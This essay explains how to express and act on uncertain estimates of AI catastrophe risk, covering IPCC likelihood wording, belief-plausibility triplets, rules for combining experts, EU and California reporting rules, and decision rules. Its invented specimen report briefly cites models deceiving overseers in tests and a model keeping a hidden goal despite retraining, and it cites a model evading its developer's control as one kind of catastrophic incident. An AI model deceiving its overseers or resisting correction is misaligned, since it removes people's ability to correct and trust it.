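The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has the best-known system for putting uncertainty into words. Its likelihood scale gives each phrase a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
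| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

A separate confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a grade by judging how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree.

Readers tend to interpret "very likely" as 65% to 75%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probabilities the authors meant. Their estimates were generally too close to 50%, even when they could look up the official definitions, but became more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the likelihood phrase in the sentence. Readers of an AI report that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" would probably also think the risk is higher than the authors intended.

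Without an agreed scale for probability words, the gap between what a writer means and what a reader understands can be even wider. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. He later said he had meant about 25%, but President Kennedy took it to mean better odds.

Verbal scales also discard information that forecasters have. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to a seven-step scale like those that intelligence agencies use. The rounding made even ordinary forecasters slightly less accurate, and superforecasters lost more accuracy. For AI risk the loss could be much greater, because the IPCC's lowest category covers everything from one in a million to 1%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% for human extinction from AI would get the same label as a forecast nearly 4,000 times lower.

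Separating likelihood from confidence is more useful. An estimate of AI catastrophe would score badly on both evidence and agreement, and readers could see that from a "low confidence" label. But they could easily misread "low confidence in an 11% risk" as "a low risk". The label also doesn't show whether the estimate could be off by a factor of two or fifty.

### How far the estimate would move

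Gregory Lewis's proposal replaces the confidence grade with a number, namely how far the forecaster expects her estimate to move with more study.

An expert's estimate should equal the average of what she expects it to be after further study. If her estimate is 11% but she thinks more study would on average raise it to 15%, she should say 15% now. She can still expect a large change without knowing its direction. For example, she might expect six months of research to either double or halve the odds, which would take 11% to about 20% or about 6%. The fall would have to be somewhat more likely than the rise for the average to stay at 11%.

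A forecaster can test a statement about resilience within months, without waiting for the outcome in 2070. She can record how much she expects further research to change her estimate, do the research, and compare the actual change with her prediction. If she expected a change of about two percentage points and her estimate moves by ten, she has learned that she underestimated her uncertainty.

An expert who reports how much further study would change her estimate has to say what kind of study she has in mind. An hour of reading may barely change the estimate, while a new experiment could change it completely. An estimate can also be stable for a bad reason, for instance because everyone she would consult relies on the same arguments.

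### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He writes the answers as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is the certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there won't be, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N, the share that the counter-evidence doesn't rule out.

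Lohn gives the example of a die with one star and two blanks visible and three sides hidden. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The Belief is 1/6, the chance of a star if none of the hidden sides has one, and the Plausibility is 4/6, the chance if they all do. Lohn gets a probability by dividing C (1/6) by C + N (3/6), which gives 1/3.

Two experts who both say 25% can have very different triplets.

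| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts can both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. The first thinks she knows everything relevant and that chance will decide the rest. The second has almost no evidence, but what little she has is three to one against a catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only "25%" from each can't tell that research might change the second expert's estimate completely and the first expert's hardly at all.

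Lohn applies this to the "concerned" and "skeptic" forecasters, whose estimates differed 250-fold. The skeptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then have the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the arguments each side gave suggest different Beliefs.

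The weakest part of the proposal is the conversion to a probability. When ignorance is nearly total, C / (C + N) is a ratio of two tiny numbers. If the second expert finds a little more evidence and raises C from 0.001 to 0.002, her probability rises from 25% to 40%. Lohn remarks in a footnote that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%, but dividing her ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 49.9% instead of 25%. An expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], who has weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, would get a probability of 100%. A modeller who uses triplets should therefore ask for the probability separately.

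### Combining triplets

Two of the three rules Lohn describes for combining experts, Dempster's rule and Yager's rule, start by multiplying each part of one expert's triplet by each part of the other's. The product of one expert's evidence for a catastrophe and the other's ignorance counts as evidence for a catastrophe. The product of one expert's evidence for a catastrophe and the other's evidence against it counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

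In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. They agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%, and Yager's gives 3%.

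The third rule, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and scales the results to add up to 1. It is meant for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. The table compares the rules for the same two experts.

| How the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
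| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

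The Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, even though the experts' figures stay the same. Most of that variation comes from how the analyst interprets the remainder, which is a good reason to ask the experts instead of guessing.

The 4.2% estimate is lower than either expert's own because Dempster's rule treats the two experts as independent sources of evidence against a catastrophe. Experts on AI risk share so much of their evidence that logarithmic pooling suits them better. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, and it gives 17% for these two experts.

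### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In his example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Only a tumour is possible according to both doctors, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and scales up what is left to 100%. The result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors thought this very unlikely.

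If one AI expert is nearly certain of catastrophe, another is nearly certain of great prosperity, and each gives 1% to long stagnation, combining their views with Dempster's rule makes stagnation certain.

Defenders of the rule point out that ordinary probability theory gives the same answer if each doctor has ruled out the other's diagnosis and the two judgements are independent evidence. The fault would then be the doctors' overconfidence. If each doctor keeps 1% for ignorance and reduces the favoured diagnosis to 98%, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and a tumour only 1.5%. But a method that can cut the probability of a tumour from 100% to 1.5% when each doctor shifts one percentage point is dangerous for a panel of overprecise experts. Yager's rule avoids the problem by treating nearly everything in the original example as ignorance. Lohn concedes that paradoxes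 like this, and the number of rival rules, are an important shortcoming.

### Whether a distribution can say the same

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, reply that they can already distinguish Lohn's two experts. The first would report 25% and say that more study would barely change that figure. The second would report a distribution with a mean of 25% but an 80% range from, say, 0.6% to 65% (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5). Unlike a triplet, this distribution also shows which values she finds more likely.

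Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve, that analysts can rarely justify. This is a fair criticism of many Monte Carlo models, which use whatever curves are convenient. But a triplet also imposes a structure, since an expert has to divide everything she knows into exact shares for, against and unknown. Few people have practised this, and researchers know far less about how well people do it than about how well they estimate probabilities. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility could be less accurate for this reason, though he says his main aim is clearer communication.

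Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, argued that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be far lower than the probability that the claim is true. But Lohn also quotes him as saying that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". A sensible compromise would be to ask experts Lohn's two questions and report their answers in words, but use a distribution for the calculation. For example, the sentence "The evidence for this is thin, and so is the evidence against it" would give a minister most of the information in the second triplet.

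### What the EU and California require

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code identifies each systemic risk, analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable before putting a model on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the analysis has to include risk modelling, which sets out the pathways to harm, and an estimate of the harm's probability and severity.

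The code allows that estimate to be a probability distribution or a qualitative score such as "moderate". It deals with uncertainty mainly by requiring companies to apply a safety margin that accounts for the limits of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The code requires more detail about timing. Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. According to the European Commission's text, they may give these estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and they must justify them, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. A modeller could report estimates of the risk itself to the same standard.

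The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. A company could therefore multiply six guessed probabilities or build a detailed simulation, and a regulator would find it hard to say which one falls short.

The State of California's law *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. When large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of these risks and the results. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally,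 normally every three months.

These reporting rules do not require a probability, a range or a level of confidence, but they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published "1%" when its own analysts had a range of 0.1% to 30% might have to defend leaving out the range, though the law does not specify whether such an omission is misleading.

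### Developers' verbal ratings

Neither set of rules requires numbers, so developers can describe their risks in words. Anthropic, for example, rated its risk "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September 2026. Readers can tell that the rating rose, but not by how much. If "very low" meant 0.1% (an invented figure), "low" might mean 0.2% or 2%. Readers also can't tell from the words alone whether the danger grew, the evidence of safety weakened or the company applied its scale differently.

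The thresholds that trigger safety measures have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues argue, for example, that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon, identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. Developers could fix much of this by publishing a range of probabilities for each word, as the IPCC does, and giving a reason whenever a rating changes.

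Numbers can also mislead readers who don't know their purpose. Murray and colleagues publish SaferAI's exact figures so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree, but advise against using the figures for decisions yet. Jackson and colleagues add that someone setting a safety threshold may need a cautious upper bound, whereas many models give a lower bound. A report should therefore label its estimate as a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

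### A specimen report

The example below reports the estimate from the start of this section. All its figures are invented. It begins with a sentence a minister could quote: "We put the risk at 11%, but thorough further study could plausibly move that figure to anywhere between 0.4% and 43%."

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems seeking power against their developers' intentions permanently disempower nearly all of humanity |
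| Date | By 31 December 2070, as estimated in October 2026 |
| Mean | 11% (the median is 5%) |
| Range | 0.4% to 43%, with 90% confidence that the estimate would fall in this range after thorough study by well-calibrated forecasters |
| Type of estimate | Central, so neither a lower nor an upper bound |
| Evidence | Thin on both sides. For: some models deceive their overseers in tests. Against: no AI system has come close to this outcome, and early accidents might lead governments to act |
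| Sources of spread | Disagreement between experts accounts for 50% of the variance in log-odds, doubt about the model's structure for 32%, and each expert's doubt about her own inputs for 18% |
| Dependence | The calculation treats these three sources as independent. If the first two have a correlation of 0.5, the mean rises to 13% and the range widens to 0.2% to 56% |
| Expected movement | Six months of research would probably double or halve the odds, which would take the mean to about 20% or 6% |
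| What would raise it | A model that keeps pursuing a hidden goal after its developer has tried to train the goal away |
| What would lower it | A training method that reliably prevents such goals, confirmed by independent researchers in much more capable models |
| When to update it | After either of these findings, the release of a much more capable model or the failure of an assumption listed here |
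| Suitable use | Comparing research priorities. The exact figures are too uncertain to show whether the risk is above or below a legal threshold of, say, 5% |

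## Deciding when the estimate is wide

A minister reads that the risk is 11%, with a range of 0.4% to 43%. She can ignore the range and use the 11% if she has only one choice to make, can't learn more before making it, and only wants to minimize expected loss. Most decisions about AI don't meet all of these conditions, so the width of the range can change the right choice.

### A single choice

An option's expected loss is its cost plus the probability of a catastrophe times the damage it would do. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage and a policy would halve its probability. A minister thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, so her mean is 2.55%. The policy lowers the expected damage by 0.5 × 2.55% × 1,000 = 12.75 units, and she should adopt it if it costs less than that. She would decide the same way if she were sure the probability was exactly 2.55%,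 because the expected damage is proportional to the probability.

In general, a policy is worth its cost if

mean probability > C / (r × L),

where C is the cost, L is the damage and r is the share of the risk that the policy removes. At a cost of 2 the threshold is 0.4%, and at a cost of 15 it is 3%. Her mean of 2.55% justifies the cheap policy but not the expensive one. She has to use the mean here and not the median.

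The formula assumes that the policy works equally well whether the risk is high or low. But AI may be risky for the same reason that safety measures fail. If the policy would remove 80% of a 0.1% risk but only 10% of a 5% risk, it prevents expected damage of 2.9. Multiplying the average effect (45%) by the average risk would give 11.5, about four times the correct figure.

### Learning before deciding

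The value of information is how much better the minister can expect to do if she learns something before she chooses. With perfect information, she would know whether the risk is 0.1%, in which case the policy prevents damage of 0.5, or 5%, in which case it prevents 25.

| Cost of the policy | Choice without information | Expected gain without information | Expected gain with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
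|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Adopt | 12.35 | 12.35 | 0 |
| 2 | Adopt | 10.75 | 11.5 | 0.75 |
| 12.75 | Either | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 15 | Reject | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy costs 2, information helps only by saving her that cost when the risk turns out to be low. If the policy costs 15, information gives her a 50% chance of gaining 10 by adopting a policy she would otherwise have rejected. Information is worth most when her mean estimate is at the threshold for adopting the policy, and it is worth nothing when her whole range is on one side of that threshold, however wide the range is.

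Real studies are less informative. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of an alarming result if the risk is 5%, and a 20% chance if the risk is 0.1%. If the policy costs 15, an alarming result would raise her mean to 4.0%, and she would adopt a policy she would otherwise reject, so the study is worth 2.55. If the policy costs 2, the same study is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave her mean at 1.1%, above the threshold of 0.4%, and she would adopt the policy anyway.

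Waiting for the result can also do harm. If the study takes a year and the policy would then prevent only 80% as much damage, waiting for perfect information has an expected gain of 9 when the policy costs 2, less than the 10.75 from acting now. When the policy costs 15, waiting still has an expected gain of 2.5, compared with zero for deciding now. So the minister should adopt the cheap policy at once and study the question before paying for the expensive one.

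### Irreversible steps

Waiting is especially valuable before an irreversible step. In another invented case, releasing a technology brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous but reduce the gain by a fifth, to 8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the developer could withdraw the technology quickly enough to limit the loss to 5, releasing it now would be worth 8.5, which is better than waiting. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

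Economists have worked out more general versions of this argument. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the dangers over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. A pause prevents learning by doing, which matters because some dangers become visible only when people build and use the technology. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm can scale up a technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more.

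This limit provably gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows and however much it underweights harm to others. But the regulator still sets the limit using her own probabilities, so a poor estimate of the risk leads to a poor limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a lot. The second reason is better, because three years without a catastrophe hardly help to distinguish an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 5%. The probability of three such years is 99.7% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

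### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, even when the average is the same. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn whether the winning ball is red or black. No probabilities can justify both preferences, since red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

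A minister with this attitude might give the 5% scenario a weight of 70% instead of 50%. Her effective risk would then be 3.5%, and she would adopt the policy that costs 15. Some people consider this a mistake and others a reasonable form of caution. If she does it, she should report the extra weight separately from the estimate so that readers can see how much of her decision comes from evidence. Otherwise, if her adviser has already chosen cautious inputs, they will count caution twice. The policy's effects and side effects are ambiguous too, and someone who dislikes that ambiguity more than the ambiguity about the risk could reject the policy.

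### Choosing the best-looking option

When a funder compares many options, she has probably overestimated the value of the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is right on average. In one of its examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten such options, the expected disappointment rises to about 1.5.

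The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their figures for this case because of a simulation error, but the general pattern remained.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average value of similar options, and to pull harder when the estimate is less precise. If the true values have a mean of m and a variance of v, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of s, then

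adjusted value = m + (estimate − m) × v / (v + s²).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety projects are worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 3, so v is 9. Project A has an estimated value of 15, and the error has a standard deviation of 4. Project B has an estimated value of 12, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted values are 8.6 for A and 11.3 for B, so the funder should choose B. The width of each range matters even though she only wants the highest expected value. After the adjustment, she can compare the means as usual.

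The difficulty is choosing m and v. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates them from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar paper, points out that both papers used this approach. The approach works well for a hundred medical trials with measured results. For AI policies, however, the average effect is itself a guess, and a funder who sets m too high will still expect too much.

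### Rules that do without a probability

Some decision theorists doubt that the minister should give the two scenarios any probabilities. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) warn against priors with little credible basis. They recommend first removing every dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For example, a policy is dominated if another costs less and removes more risk. This step is uncontroversial, but it usually leaves several options, and they accept that no single rule for choosing among them is best.

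Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means finding how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they agree only in special cases. The next table adds a weaker policy to the one that costs 15 and halves the risk. The weaker policy costs 6 and removes a fifth of the risk.

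| Option | Loss if the risk is 0.1% | Loss if the risk is 5% | Expected loss at even odds | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 50 | **25.5** | 50 | 10 |
| Weaker policy | 6.8 | 46 | 26.4 | 46 | **6** |
| Stronger policy | 15.5 | 40 | 27.75 | **40** | 14.5 |

Each rule leads to a different choice (in bold). The minister would do nothing if she were minimising expected loss, choose the weaker policy if she were minimising regret, and choose the stronger one if she were following maximin.

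Maximin depends entirely on the worst scenario on the list. If an adviser adds a scenario in which the risk is 50%, then under maximin the minister should pay up to 156 for the stronger policy rather than settle for the weaker one, even if nobody thinks the new scenario is likely. Someone who uses the top of a range, or Lohn's Plausibility, as her probability is doing much the same. Maximin also gives little help if both options could end in disaster, for example if a pause would let a more reckless country take the lead.

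A stranger fault of minimax regret is that an option the minister rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose a fourth policy costs 30 and removes all the risk. Its largest regret is 29, so she would never choose it under this rule. But adding it raises the other options' regret in the 5% scenario. The stronger policy then has the smallest maximum regret, at 14.5, so she would switch to it from the weaker policy.

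According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret is less so. A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), combines regret with expected value. The researchers built 100 model structures from published work, averaged over the uncertain numbers within each structure, and then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across structures. This method suits the difference between parameter and structural uncertainty well. An AI version could compare several chains without giving each a probability of being right, but the answer would still depend on which chains the analyst included.

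Robust decision making is a broader method with the same aim. Analysts test a policy in many scenarios, find those in which it does badly, and change the policy to cope with them. They look for a policy that does acceptably in almost all scenarios, even if it isn't the best in any of them. This is good for finding weak points, for example that a monitoring plan fails if developers can hide large training runs. But people have to decide what "acceptably" and "almost all" mean, which brings back judgements about probability. For instance, no AI policy does acceptably in a scenario where humanity dies out regardless, so the analyst has to leave that scenario out or treat it as unlikely.

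### Limits and safety margins

A regulator may want to set a maximum risk instead of weighing costs and benefits each time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. The paper leaves the level of the limit to policymakers. In the five industries it reviews, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators require firm guarantees against certain failures as well as risk estimates. AI developers can rarely give such guarantees because they don't understand their AI systems well enough.

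A limit of 5% is ambiguous when the estimate is wide. The minister's median is exactly 5%, but her mean is more than twice that. A regulator who wants a safety margin could require the top of the range to be below the limit.

Judging developers by the top of their range rewards overprecision. Suppose two developers both have a median estimate of 0.5% (invented figures). One says the odds could be off by a factor of three, so her range ends at 1.5% and she passes. The other says a factor of 15, so her range ends at 7.5% and she fails, though she may be the more honest of the two. The regulator therefore needs ranges from people who don't gain by making them narrow, and needs to test their calibration on questions with known answers.

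Margins also accumulate if the modeller adds one at every step. With the invented ranges for Carlsmith's six inputs, adding a margin to each input would raise the top of the final range from about 10% (for independent inputs) to 34%. A single margin on the final result is easier to understand and defend.

A limit on risk can also conflict with a promise to avoid long delays. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. A steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so she can make both promises only if she could keep them even at the lowest productivity she can't rule out.

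In his main scenario, the most capable model would have 57 times the permitted risk without new safety research. Getting below the limit would take about 5.8 halvings of that risk. At his central estimate of productivity, this would take 17.2 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety. The regulator has 30 months in all, 12 more than development would take at full speed. She can therefore keep both promises only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, of the central estimate.

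One way to keep both promises is to do only safety research for some months and then follow the full-speed path, reaching every milestone that many months late. This requires somewhat higher productivity. At the lowest productivity at which one version of this plan works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the central estimate, the smallest loss to customers under a plan of this kind would be only 4.1%. Evidence that rules out low productivity is therefore valuable even if the central estimate stays the same. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present them as measurements.

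### How much to spend on safety

The economist Charles Jones applied expected-loss reasoning to AI safety spending. He started with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

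In the model that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses, a typical person decides what share of income to spend on safety before a single moment of danger. If x is that share, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. The person spends until one more dollar is worth as much in consumption today as in added safety. The baseline ignores future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input evenly from a range.

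| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The baseline result is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The main version of the simulations gave a lower average, but its results varied widely.

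| Simulations | Average share of GDP | Zero spending is best | At least 1% of GDP is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
| Some value placed on future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing was best in model runs where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but he thought it was far above present spending.

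Jones solved each run as if the person choosing knew all the inputs, so the 8.1% figure is an average of 10 million perfectly informed choices. A government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which run it is in, and the best single level could be higher or lower than 8.1%. Solving the model for that single level would also show how much it would be worth to learn each input before choosing.

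A more serious problem with the baseline is that Jones's equations appear to count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. By his figures, eliminating the entire 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP, or 12% a year for ten years. Yet optimal spending in his model is 15.8% a year to eliminate only a third of it. Counting ten years of both is equivalent to making the risk ten times smaller, so optimal spending would be 15.8% a year for a 10% risk and zero for a 1% risk.

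On this reading, a risk of 5% would still justify spending about 8% of GDP a year, and spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of around 2.4%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was above that level, at 3%, and the median superforecaster's was below it, at 0.38%, though both estimates covered the longer period to 2100. Whether to spend would therefore depend on which group's estimate is used, whereas Jones presents his result as holding across most plausible inputs. The case for some spending is stronger than this suggests, because the first few billion dollars of research may well do more per dollar than his formula assumes.

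*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if it is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. This amount applies to a world where AI makes everyone much richer. Since no spending can guarantee complete safety, it is an upper limit on what to spend on research that might fail.

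### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject. A forecaster could supply such reasons in three ways, but they think none of them works for AI extinction.

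An inductive estimate comes from similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of other drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

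A deductive estimate comes from a theory. One example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out what the man is looking for and where it could be. Estimates of asteroid risk combine theory with observation, since physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage and astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts. For AI, the unknowns concern technology and government, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

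That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. A good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because long-run forecasts are hard to test. They argue that allowing for errors in the model doesn't help either, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

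They also fear how people will use the numbers. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it justifies any sacrifice. Pascal's wager similarly argues for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. They want governments to reject policies that restrict AI development, and say such restrictions would probably increase the risk. They want governments to prefer policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and to respond faster to new evidence.

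The essay makes a persuasive case that the evidence is poor, and the wide ranges in this field support it. Its argument that poor evidence justifies rejecting restrictions is much weaker. A minister who refuses to name a number still acts as though the risk were on one side of a threshold. In the first example, rejecting the policy that costs 15 makes sense on expected loss only if the mean risk is below 3%. Leaving that assumption unstated makes the judgement harder to challenge without making it more reliable.

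Readers of the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would probably raise it. One reader asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Another imagined national security experts estimating a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons within a year. Few governments would ignore that estimate, even though nobody could derive it from data or theory.

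Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote, where they say the burden of evidence is unequal because people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so those people must defend their numbers first. This is a reasonable way to decide who has to give reasons in public. But it doesn't show that the risk is low, and a government that follows it may accept a higher expected loss for the sake of legitimacy.

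One reader strengthens their case by pointing out that a policy decision depends on how much the policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) figure doesn't measure. Climate modellers can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. But nobody can say clearly what AI risk would be without safety work, because companies also make their systems more controllable to satisfy customers who want them to follow instructions.

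### Which policies each argument reaches

The table applies the minister's estimate to three policies with invented thresholds. The last column shows the chance that thorough study would leave her estimate above each threshold.

| Policy | Mean risk at which it is worth its cost | Chance of ending up above that |
|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports and fund independent tests | 0.4% | 95% |
| Delay the release of a new model by several months | 5% | 50% |
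| Stop frontier AI development | 30% | 10% |

Incident reports and independent tests would also expose ordinary faults, fraud and security problems, so they meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard as well as the expected-loss test. Research useful only against a loss of human control fails their standard because it does nothing if the risk is negligible, but their argument about freedom hardly applies to a research grant. The reply about implicit numbers is strong here, since refusing even a small budget implies great confidence that the risk is tiny.

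The minister's mean of 11% is above the threshold for the delay, but there is an even chance that thorough study would reverse the decision. She should ask how long the study would take and whether the release is reversible. A short delay is easier to justify before publishing a model's weights than before releasing a model that the developer can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public reasons is a strong one here, because the delay places a large burden on particular companies and users. The developer's tests of the model could supply reasons that people can check, which a forecast for 2070 can't.

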